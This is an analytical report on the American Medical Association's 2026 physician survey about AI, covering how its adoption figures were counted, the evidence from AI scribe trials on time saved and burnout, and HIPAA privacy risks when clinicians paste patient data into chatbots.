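# Physicians' concerns about AI and the safeguards they want: the American Medical Association's 2026 survey

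## The survey: who was asked, how, and what its numbers can show

In early 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, surveyed 1,692 US physicians about artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. It published the results in March as the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of the respondents, 76% said AI tools give them an advantage in caring for patients, a share that has risen since 2023. When asked what would ease the adoption of a tool in their own practice, 88% rated it important that a trusted body validates the tool's safety and efficacy and keeps monitoring it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy from their practice or hospital and from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Patient privacy was the only item on a list of ten where more respondents expected AI to harm than to help.

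The AMA brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, publishes the medical journal *JAMA* and lobbies on health policy, including AI. It uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", to stress that the tools assist physicians, but the term covers the same software as "artificial intelligence". The survey's central question listed 17 "use cases", including summaries of medical research, drafts of visit notes, translation and help with diagnosis. The survey therefore counts a physician who uses AI only for translation as a user, just like one who consults it about a diagnosis.

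### Who answered

The survey ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026. The median respondent had 20 years in practice after training and spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care. Group practices employed 38% of the sample, hospitals 24% and medical schools 9%, while 11% practised alone. Practice owners made up 23% of the sample. The South accounted for 35% of respondents, and each of the other three regions for 21% or 22%. A quarter worked in primary care and a fifth in hospital-based specialties.

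The AMA does not compare this profile with that of the whole profession, so the report does not show whether, for example, surgeons or solo practitioners are underrepresented. The AMA also does not list membership among the characteristics it collected, so readers cannot tell whether the sample leans towards members.

The survey's trends draw on two earlier waves. The first surveyed 1,081 physicians in August 2023, according to the AMA press release *Physicians enthusiastic but cautious about health care AI*. The second surveyed 1,183 in November 2024. The AMA (2025) reports in *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* that the second sample came from the AMA Physician Professional Data file, the association's own database of physicians, and that the questionnaire was on the Qualtrics survey platform. The 2026 methodology pages do not include this information.

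It is also hard to tell whether the mix of respondents changed. Primary care physicians made up 39% of the sample in 2024 and 25% in 2026, but the 2026 survey counted paediatricians (10%) and obstetricians and gynaecologists (6%) separately, and the 2024 survey may have included some or all of them in primary care. The share of owners fell from 26% to 23%.

### What the 81% counts

The AMA's press release for the 2026 wave, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", more than double the 38% in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* repeats the 81% figure, describing it as the share who currently use the technology.

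The chart behind the 81% figure supports a lower number, 72%. The AMA asked physicians which of the 17 use cases they currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, 9% were unsure which use cases their practice offers, and 19% reported none. The AMA added the first two groups to get 81% and labeled the total "any awareness or use". That label is strange, since physicians who don't know what their practice offers lack awareness. The AMA's methodology pages define explicit use as choosing one or more named use cases, which only the 72% did.

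| Wave | Answered | Named a use case | Unsure | None | AMA's headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1,081 | 38% | no such option | 62% | 38% |
| November 2024 | 1,183 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 66% |
| January–February 2026 | 1,342 | 72% | 9% | 19% | 81% |

The 2024 headline has the same flaw. The AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (2025) announced that 66% of physicians reported using AI, and only the 2026 report splits that figure into 48% who named a use and 18% who were unsure. Answers to another question in the 2024 wave had hinted at the problem, with 32% of physicians certain that they used clinical AI tools at work and 25% certain that they used administrative ones.

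Whether adoption appears to have slowed or sped up depends on the series used. The waves were 15 and then 14 months apart. In the headline series, use rose by 28 points and then by 15, which looks as if few new users were left. In the series of named uses, it rose by 10 points and then by 24, so adoption sped up.

Physicians who were unsure in 2023 had to either name a use case or report none. Most probably reported none, so the 38% for 2023 can be compared fairly directly with the 72% for 2026. If some guessed at a use, the real 2023 figure was lower and the rise steeper. The reported rise is a factor of 1.9, slightly less than the doubling in the press release. The longer list of use cases in 2026 (17, up from 15) may have raised that year's figure slightly, but only by adding physicians whose sole use of AI was one of the two new items, patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patient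 simulations for training.

The association also reports that physicians now have 2.3 use cases on average, up from 1.1 in 2023. That average must include physicians who don't use AI. If it covered only the 72% who do, all 17 use cases would add up to just 1.7 per respondent, but the seven most common alone add up to 179%, or 1.8 per respondent. Dividing each year's average by that year's share of users gives about 2.9 use cases per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026. So nearly all of the growth came from new users, and the number of use cases per user rose only slightly.

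About 350 of the 1,692 respondents did not answer the use question. The share of users in the full sample would be 57% if all these nonrespondents were non-users and 78% if they were all users, which is still below the headline figure.

The results are all self-reported. The AMA did not check whether the tools were in place, and it acknowledges that part of the rise may reflect physicians getting better at recognising AI in software they already had. The phrase "incorporate into your practice" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a chatbot on the physician's own phone or a system the hospital bought. The "unsure" answer, however, concerns only what the practice offers.

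### Sampling error, and the larger unknowns

The number of respondents varies widely by question. All 1,692 answered the question on whether AI gives them an advantage in patient care, but only 1,603 answered on the expected effects of AI, 1,490 on what would help adoption, 1,419 on the ranking of government actions and 1,163 on the loss of clinical skills. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is because respondents did not have to answer every question, as they did in earlier waves. The question on when physicians expect to start using a tool has 1,040 respondents because the association asked only those who found the use case relevant. The question on what evidence they look for has 422, and the report contains no explanation for the lower number.

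In 2023 and 2024 the AMA counted only people who finished the questionnaire. In 2026 it also counted "qualified partial responses". If finishing means answering every question asked of all respondents, then at most 1,163 people finished in 2026, about as many as in 2024, and the sample grew because the counting rule changed. The effect on the trends is harder to guess. Physicians with little interest in AI seem more likely to quit partway, and only the 2026 results include the early answers of people who quit.

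For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people who answered and p is the share who gave a certain answer. In 95 of 100 such samples the result would land within that distance of the truth. The margin is widest when p is one half, which gives:

- 2.4 points for n = 1,692
- 2.9 points for n = 1,163
- 4.8 points for n = 422

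Margins of error are wider for subgroups, and the AMA does not report how many respondents each subgroup figure is based on. Primary care physicians made up a quarter of the whole sample. If they also made up a quarter of those who answered the question on skills, the margin of error for their figure is 5.7 percentage points.

These calculations are useful only for ruling out differences too small to distinguish from sampling error. The share of physicians more excited than concerned about AI went from 35% in 2024 to 37% in 2026, but the margin of error on that difference is 3.6 points, so there may have been no change. The rise in named uses from 48% to 72% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

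But the formula assumes that every physician in the country had the same chance of ending up in the sample, and nothing in the report supports that assumption. The methodology pages do not state how the AMA recruited respondents, how many it approached, what fraction replied, or whether it weighted the answers to match the profession. Participation was voluntary, and a physician who already uses AI has more reason to open a questionnaire about it. If 60% of all physicians used AI and users were 1.7 times as likely to reply as non-users, 72% of respondents would be users. A larger sample would not reduce this kind of error. It would most likely inflate the figure for AI use, but it could push the results on privacy or liability in either direction, since physicians may reply because they are alarmed about AI or because they are enthusiastic about it.

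Weighting can change a survey's results. The CDC's *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates* come from a survey of 1,725 physicians, almost the same size as the AMA's, weighted to represent 415,475 doctors in office-based or outpatient care. Primary care physicians make up 36% of the records but 43% of the estimated total after weighting, and the agency prints a standard error beside that figure. Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, explains how the Pew Research Center surveyed the general public for its October 2026 results on AI in healthcare, using a nationally representative panel of randomly selected people. The AMA may well have been as careful as either, but readers cannot tell from its report.

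Comparisons across the three waves need extra caution because, as the AMA acknowledges, its updates "limit strict comparability". Some questions, including those on skill loss and on patients' use of AI, are new in 2026 and so have no trend. Some earlier results also differ slightly between reports, which matters because some of the trends are small too. The AMA's 2025 report put the share of physicians who saw an advantage for patient care at 63% in 2023 and 68% in 2024, but the 2026 report gives 65% and 69% for the same waves without explaining the change.

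The safe figure for the sample size is 1,692 physicians, the number given in the report. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, an article on the AMA's own news site, gives "nearly 1,700". TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 2,051, a figure that appears in none of the association's accounts. It could be the number who started the questionnaire before the AMA removed 359 people who were ineligible or had answered too little, but that is a guess. TechTarget reported the use of AI more accurately than the press release did, giving 72%.

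### The AMA's interest in the results

The AMA campaigns on several of the issues its survey asked about. In 2026 it put forward a framework for liability when clinical AI is involved, and a survey in which physicians rank liability first could help it promote that framework. It also set out how it wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that counts as a medical device, to oversee generative AI. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine.

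None of this is evidence that the association tampered with the answers. It printed the wording of most questions, and its own chart shows the split between 72% and 9%. Its interest could more easily affect which questions it asked, which answers it offered and which number it put at the top of the press release. In 2024, for example, the AMA asked physicians to rank five government actions, none of which concerned liability. In 2026 it offered seven, including one on liability, which ranked first. Respondents were free to put it last, so the result does tell us something about their priorities. But all seven options called for more oversight or for new or clearer rules, and a ranking gave respondents no way to answer that none of them would help, so the results can't show how many physicians want regulation in the first place.

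### Other measures of physicians' use of AI

Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. The platform's monthly active users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 to 703,265 between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the paper, reports that 952,008 clinicians used the platform over the whole period, of whom 556,200 were physicians.

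The United States has roughly a million active physicians, so more than half of them had asked this platform at least one question by the middle of 2026. If physicians make up the same share of monthly users as of all users, about 58%, some 410,000 physicians, or four in ten, used it in June. The nearest figure in the AMA survey is the 39% who said they use AI for summaries of research and standards of care. The two numbers measure different things, five months apart, and their closeness is partly luck. Still, given the logs, it is hard to argue that the survey's results wildly overstated physicians' use of AI. The logs also cover only one product, so total use is at least this high.

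O'Reilly repeats an estimate from OpenEvidence's own publicity that 40% of US doctors use the platform every day, which fits less well. If it were right, nearly every physician in the survey who uses AI for research summaries would have to use OpenEvidence daily, and the number of daily users would be about the same as the rough monthly figure above.

The *JAMA* study also has commercial interests behind it. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, the AMA's family of journals, licenses its content to the platform, according to iamedicale.org's *OpenEvidence* (2026). The same article reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next, which suggests habit more than curiosity. But the logs don't measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

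Results from other surveys vary. Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reports that Doximity, which runs an online professional network for physicians, found that more than 65% of physicians surveyed used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. Doximity's measure is stricter than the AMA's and came seven months later, so the two results are compatible. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* reports 658 replies from a professional society, equal to 2% of its members, and labels them a convenience sample. Of those respondents, 31% used AI tools from outside their institution, such as ChatGPT, and 52% worked in practices with institutional AI.

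Physicians' use of AI is probably higher now than it was in January 2026, whatever the right figure was then. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that a newer survey had found that use had risen sharply over the year, with many physicians relying on AI to review the literature and make clinical decisions.

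## Expected effects on care, workload and burnout

In the AMA survey, 1,603 physicians answered the question "How do you anticipate tools using AI will impact the following factors?" by rating ten factors from 1 (very harmful) to 5 (very helpful), with 3 meaning neither. Four of the factors concern the physician's own working life: efficiency, cognitive overload, stress and burnout, and revenue. The other six are diagnostic ability, clinical outcomes, patient convenience, patient privacy, the patient-physician relationship, and value-based care (in which insurers pay for results rather than the number of services). Presumably, a physician who rated AI "helpful" for burnout or cognitive overload expected AI to reduce it.

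Work efficiency was rated highest, with 78% of respondents choosing 4 or 5. Fierce Healthcare reports 74% for diagnostic ability and 64% for cognitive overload. Respondents were almost evenly split on the relationship with patients, and privacy was the only area where more of them expected harm than benefit. Ratings for cognitive overload changed most. The American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) gives 40% for 2023 and 48% for 2024, so the share rose another 16 points in the latest survey. Efficiency rose from 75% to 78% after 2024 and diagnostic ability from 72% to 74%, but both increases are small enough to be sampling error.

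The AMA published the "helpful" share for only five of the ten factors, not including stress and burnout. The chart seems to list the factors from most to least helpful, and stress and burnout comes sixth, below cognitive overload (64%) and above the relationship with patients (38%), so its share is probably between those two. The AMA's *Physicians’ greatest use for AI?* reports that the share was 54% in 2024, up from 44% a year earlier.

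Privacy's position as the only net-negative factor also depends on which factors the 2026 report includes. For the 2024 wave, the American Medical Association published ratings for 20 factors, including patient safety, which 56% expected AI to help, and health equity, which came second to last at 33%. Neither is among the ten factors in the 2026 report, although its methodology pages name equity as one of the questionnaire's topics. Equity may or may not have been net harmful in 2026, since a "helpful" share of about a third is compatible with either result.

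### Seeing an advantage and worrying anyway

The AMA tracked two broader questions across all three waves of its survey: how much of an advantage AI tools give physicians in caring for their patients, and how the "potential increased use of AI" in their professional lives makes them feel.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives an advantage in patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
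| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | 23% |

The AMA did not report the last figure for 2026. It is 100% minus the reported 37% and 40%, so rounding could shift it by a point. The share who see an advantage has risen by seven points since 2024, more than sampling error alone would explain. The share who are more concerned has also fallen by more than sampling error would explain since 2023, but most of that drop came before the 2024 survey. The middle group's share has barely changed.

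In 2026, 76% of physicians saw at least some advantage in AI, but the report doesn't show how many saw a definite advantage. In 2024, 28% saw a definite advantage and 40% saw only "some", so readers can't tell which group accounts for the growth since then.

If 76% of physicians see an advantage and 63% are at least as concerned as excited, at least 39% must belong to both groups, because the two percentages add up to 139%. These answers are compatible because the first question is about what the tools do for patient care now, and the second is about wider use in future. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% of those who rated the ten factors expected AI both to help their efficiency and to harm patient privacy. Someone who gives those two ratings could reasonably answer "equally excited and concerned".

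### What physicians said about burnout

The AMA asked a smaller group of 1,262 physicians how AI "could affect physician wellbeing and burnout" and let them select every answer that applied. Of these, 73% selected reduced administrative work through automation, and 70% selected "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks".

The AMA presents these answers as evidence that physicians see AI easing burnout, but respondents were only ticking ways in which AI *could affect* wellbeing, for better or worse. A physician who dreads AI replacing clinical tasks had as much reason to tick the second answer as one who looks forward to it. The report does not list the other options, so it is unclear whether respondents could say that AI would add to their stress.

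The ten-factor question is more relevant because it asked directly about help and harm. Only 13% of physicians expected AI to worsen stress and burnout, but the other 87% includes both those who expected relief and those who expected no effect. If between 38% and 64% expected relief, then between 23% and 49% expected no effect. That is a large share, given that 73% expect automation to reduce administrative work.

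A physician could expect AI to save time without easing burnout, because the physician may still have to check the notes it writes, or the employer may fill the spare minutes with another appointment. Physicians may also feel better without saving any time, and the trials have found something like this.

### How much time AI scribes save

The best evidence on these expectations comes from ambient AI scribes, tools that record the conversation during a visit and draft the note for the physician to edit. In the AMA survey, 28% of physicians said they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% said they used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

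Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial, published as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), ran for two months from November 2024. Nabla cut the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Physicians using DAX spent 1.7% less time per note than the control group, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

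The saving is small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial to 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. The control group, which used no AI, also got 18 seconds faster. The net saving was therefore 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes on a day with 20 notes. One reason the saving is small is that physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds in each.

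*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on a trial at UW Health in Wisconsin that gave an AI scribe made by Abridge to 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians. Practitioners were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. With the scribe, practitioners spent nearly 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* puts the reduction in documentation time at 30 minutes a day, but this appears to be the trial's figure for work outside working hours. When the researchers removed the top 3% of observations, the 30-minute reduction fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

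The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomized. It tracked how 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions spent their time, and compared the changes among the 1,809 who received an AI scribe with the changes among those who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a reduction of about 10%. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt, so the adopters may have been those who stood to gain more. Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* notes that only 32% of adopters used it that often.

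Physicians who expect AI to make their work more efficient are right, at least for scribes, but the time saved is closer to a quarter of an hour a day than to an hour. It is unclear whether scribes also reduce after-hours work. Rotenstein and colleagues found a drop of 3 minutes, which was not statistically significant in their main analysis, though some of their alternative analyses found a significant reduction. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at an academic medical centre try two scribes in turn. They also saw little effect on "pajama time", the charting that clinicians do outside scheduled hours.

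Adopters in the five-site study saw about half a patient more per week, worth an estimated $167 a month in revenue per clinician, so employers did not simply convert the saved minutes into appointments. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, slightly less than documentation time did, so adopters may have spent a little of the saved time on other work in the record.

Physicians' impressions of how much time they save are unreliable. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at a single medical group in which software logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note-writing, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants, however, reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two measures cover slightly different work, but the logs included only frequent users, who should have saved the most, so the real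 gap may be wider. The AMA's efficiency figures are also based on physicians' impressions and expectations.

### Why burnout falls even when little time is saved

Burnout was a main outcome of the Wisconsin trial. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), a substantial drop from the pre-trial average of about 2.5. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which was below the researchers' threshold for a meaningful improvement.

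Burnout was a secondary outcome in the UCLA trial, and Lukac's team wants larger trials to confirm the result. Several of the same researchers then tested a different tool, the chart summaries built into Epic's electronic health record. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises that randomised trial, which followed 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties for 90 days. Both trials measured task load (how demanding the work feels) on a 400-point scale, so the three tools can be roughly compared.

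| Tool | Time saved relative to control group | Change in task load | Change in work exhaustion (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 9.5% of time per note | −31.7 | −0.23 |
| DAX Copilot | 1.7%, not significant | −39.9 | −0.32 |
| Epic chart summaries | 1.2 seconds per encounter | −27.4 | −0.24 |

The confidence intervals for the two scribes are wide, and Nabla's just include zero for both task load and exhaustion, so the tools can't be ranked with confidence. But relief clearly did not correspond to time saved. Clinicians using either DAX or Epic's tool found their work less demanding, although DAX saved no measurable time and Epic's tool saved about a second.

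Perhaps the tools reduce mental effort rather than time. A physician who no longer has to memorise a conversation while typing can attend to the patient, and the ten Wisconsin practitioners interviewed after the trial described more focus on patients and a lower mental load. This would also fit the AMA survey, where expectations that AI would help rose most for cognitive overload.

The other possibility is that people feel better because they expect to. Researchers cannot hide from physicians whether software is drafting their notes, and burnout scores are self-reported. The Wisconsin team admitted only practitioners who were willing to use the tool, and the comparison group knew it was still waiting for access. The Epic trial gives this explanation some support. According to Yesil Science, clinicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries, and the rate halved between the first month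 and the third. A tool that people mostly ignored is unlikely to have spared them much effort, though some may have found it reassuring to have a summary at hand. Both mechanisms probably contribute, and a trial that gave the control group a dummy tool or a different kind of support would help to separate them.

Studies with weaker designs had mixed results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no control group. The single-group pilot found no significant change in burnout. Chowdhury and colleagues found lower burnout with both scribes they tested, but every participant had one, so the trial did not compare using a scribe with working without one.

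*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies of AI scribes. The prediction interval for its pooled burnout estimates, which is the range where a new study's result would probably fall, includes the possibility of no effect. A hospital that buys a scribe can therefore reasonably hope for less burnout among its physicians, but a reduction isn't assured.

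### Errors in the notes

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. UCLA Health lists omitted information and wrong pronouns as the most common errors, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann report that 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. However, a language model scored the notes, and accuracy varied more from note to note than any other quality it rated, so some notes may be poor despite the good average.

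These errors limit how much time a scribe can save, because someone has to find them. The trials' figures for time in notes already include the time physicians spend correcting drafts in the record, but not the effects of errors that nobody corrects. A physician who saves time by reading drafts less carefully would look more efficient in the logs. Among users of Epic's summaries, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations.

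Most of these results come from software from 2024 and early 2025. Newer scribes may make fewer mistakes and save more time, although the tool in the Epic trial, which ran in early 2026, saved the least time.

### Diagnostic assistance

The scribe trials can't test whether AI will help physicians diagnose, the expectation that came second in the survey. The nearest result is from Wisconsin, where professional coders judged how well the diagnosis codes on the bill matched the note. Notes drafted with AI averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. The difference is an improvement in paperwork, since the scores don't measure whether the diagnoses were correct.

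The evidence on workload is much thinner for diagnostic tools than for scribes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence as very low certainty, both for AI that reads medical images and for software that advises on clinical decisions. Two of the studies it covers found that AI added to the workload. One tested software that marks suspicious areas on images, and the other tested automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both tools give clinicians something extra to look at, whereas a scribe takes over a task they already had. Such a tool could still be worth having if it caught disease that physicians miss, but the benefit would go to patients, and physicians might be busier.

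In the AMA's survey, 74% of physicians expect AI to help with diagnostic ability, but only 17% report using it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Some who expect this help but don't use AI for assistive diagnosis may be thinking of research summaries, since 39% of physicians use AI for these and they can inform a diagnosis. Even so, many of the physicians who expect AI to improve their diagnoses have probably never used a tool built for that purpose.

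## Patient privacy

Of the physicians who rated AI's expected effects, 41% thought it would harm patient privacy, so most did not predict harm. Privacy was the only factor that more physicians expected AI to harm than to help. The AMA does not label the share who thought AI would help privacy, but it must be below 41%, which leaves roughly 18% or more who expected neither.

In 2026, the AMA added a survey question about how concerned physicians were about patient privacy when using AI tools. For tools that their institution provides or sponsors, 42% were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 71% for other tools. If the same people answered both parts, at least 29% of them worried about outside tools but not about their institution's. The AMA doesn't say how many physicians answered this question, but a gap this wide would exceed sampling error even with the smallest sample size given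 in its report.

Respondents may have differed on whether the question meant physicians' or patients' use of AI. The printed wording fits physicians' use better, but the AMA's methodology pages list the question among those on patients' own use, so some may have pictured a patient uploading a test result. "Institutional" is also unclear for practice owners, many of whom choose the software themselves.

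### Where a visit summary goes

Suppose a physician wants to turn this invented visit summary into a plain-English letter: "Ana Ruiz, record number 448201, seen on 3 March 2026 at the Oak Street clinic, newly diagnosed with a rare adrenal tumour, started on a blood pressure drug." The physician can paste it into an AI tool the hospital has under contract or into a free chatbot on a phone.

The relevant law in both cases is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule governs "protected health information", roughly any health information that someone could link to a particular person. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule applies to health plans, certain healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their data. These organisations may share patient information with a company that works for them, known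 as a business associate, if the company first signs a business associate agreement promising to protect it. HHS's examples of business associates include an independent medical transcriptionist, who does much the same job as an AI scribe.

The contracted tool sends the summary to the vendor's servers, and the vendor may pass it to a second company that supplies the model or the computing. That company must also protect the summary, because a subcontractor that handles the information is a business associate under the regulation, as quoted by Compliancy Group. The agreement must state what the vendor may do with the summary and require safeguards against any other use. HHS says the hospital may not share information for the vendor's independent purposes, except for the vendor's management and administration. If the hospital learns of a material violation, it must take reasonable steps to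 get it fixed and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible.

How long the vendor keeps the text depends on the terms. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied patients' notes at Texas Children's Hospital using models on Amazon's cloud, under an agreement that barred retaining the data or training on it. OpenAI offers hospitals ChatGPT for Healthcare, which includes retention controls and audit logs, and does not use their data for training.

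With the free chatbot, the summary goes to the chatbot company through the physician's personal account, and the hospital has no log of it. There is no business associate agreement, so the physician has disclosed Ana Ruiz's diagnosis to a company with no right to receive it. The physician has probably also broken the company's terms. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers to use OpenAI's services with protected health information unless they have an agreement, and ordinary consumer ChatGPT is not listed in OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*.

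The company may also keep the summary and train its models on it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default and that some keep the chats indefinitely.

HIPAA treats asking a chatbot differently from asking a colleague, even though the two may feel alike. The physician could send the same summary to a specialist treating Ana Ruiz without a business associate agreement, because the rule exempts disclosures to another healthcare provider for treatment. That exemption doesn't cover disclosures to a software company, which is not a healthcare provider.

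According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, individual US clinicians now have a third route, a free product whose content the company does not use for training. Clinicians can accept a business associate agreement in the settings, but only if they are authorised to sign one. A solo practitioner presumably is, but a hospital employee may well not be and could easily accept it anyway.

### What de-identification can and cannot do

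The physician could instead remove the details that identify the patient. Foley's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes the two methods HIPAA allows. Under "expert determination", a qualified expert applies statistical methods and concludes that the risk of identification is very small. Under "safe harbor", someone removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, dates and record numbers, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. The Privacy Rule does not restrict information de-identified by either method, so a physician could paste it into any chatbot.

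Safe harbor requires deleting at least Ana Ruiz's name, her record number, the date of her visit and the clinic. Removing such details is easy in a single sentence but much harder in a long note. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 notes from children with cancer, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best overall, removing 96% of them and leaving about two per note. Many of those it missed were local identifiers, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers named those categories in the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed.

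The human annotators also missed some identifiers. The models flagged 414 candidates missing from their answer key, and an expert who checked 49 of these confirmed all 49. If trained annotators overlook identifiers, a physician deleting them between appointments will probably overlook more. Older automated tools can do far worse on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary-based tools found 97%.

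Federal guidance acknowledges that both methods leave some risk even when deletion is perfect, according to JD Supra. A rare tumour may be enough to identify a patient if the reader also knows which hospital treated her and roughly when. Palacios and colleagues describe hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses but listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. Researchers compared the data with news reports and matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

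### Four worries in one word

The AMA did not define "privacy" in the survey's published questions or ask which privacy risks respondents had in mind. There are at least four such risks, and a contract protects against some much better than others.

| Worry | What it would mean for Ana Ruiz | What a business associate agreement does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosure | Her summary reaches a company with no right to it | Makes the disclosure lawful, within set limits |
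| Reuse for training | The company uses her summary to improve its model | Bars this unless the agreement and the law allow it |
| Re-identification | Someone recognises her in data without her name | Little, once the data legally counts as de-identified |
| Breach of a vendor | Outsiders get into the company's files | Requires safeguards, which may fail |

This suggests one explanation for the gap between 71% and 42%. A hospital contract gives physicians good reason to worry less about patient data being disclosed or used to train AI, but it offers less reassurance about hackers, so physicians who fear hacking might be concerned about both kinds of tool. Security may also help explain the gap, because hospitals can check it before they buy a tool. A physician in the Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* worries that some AI tools lack security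 built for large organisations or could share patient data with outside developers.

But differences between the tools may explain only part of the gap. Physicians may worry less about an institutional product because someone else chose it and will take much of the blame if it goes wrong. Asking about the two kinds of tool together may also encourage physicians to rate one as worse. The survey can't separate these explanations.

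### How often clinicians use unapproved tools

The best-known figures come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which surveyed 518 people in healthcare in December 2025, half of them providers and half administrators. Of these, 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work. Fierce Healthcare reports that 17% had used one. One in ten reported using such a tool for direct patient care. Half of respondents cited the need for faster workflows as a reason for using these tools. Only 29% of providers were aware of their workplace's main AI policies.

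Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software to hospitals, so it benefits if they worry about unapproved alternatives. But the use of unapproved tools could also be underreported, since people may not admit to breaking a rule or may not know that there is one. The emergency physicians who used tools from outside their institution were not necessarily breaking a rule, because outside tools aren't always forbidden.

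These figures do not show how often patient information is improperly disclosed. A physician who asks a public chatbot about the usual dose of a drug discloses no patient information. The surveys did not measure the share of clinicians who paste identifiable notes into these chatbots, which is the figure that would matter most.

### What has gone wrong so far

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*; Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*). The file was a spreadsheet with names, record numbers, treatment dates and medications, but no Social Security numbers (*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients*, 2026). The hospital had the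 employee delete the conversation, but because it had no contract with the AI company, it could do little more than ask the company to remove the data.

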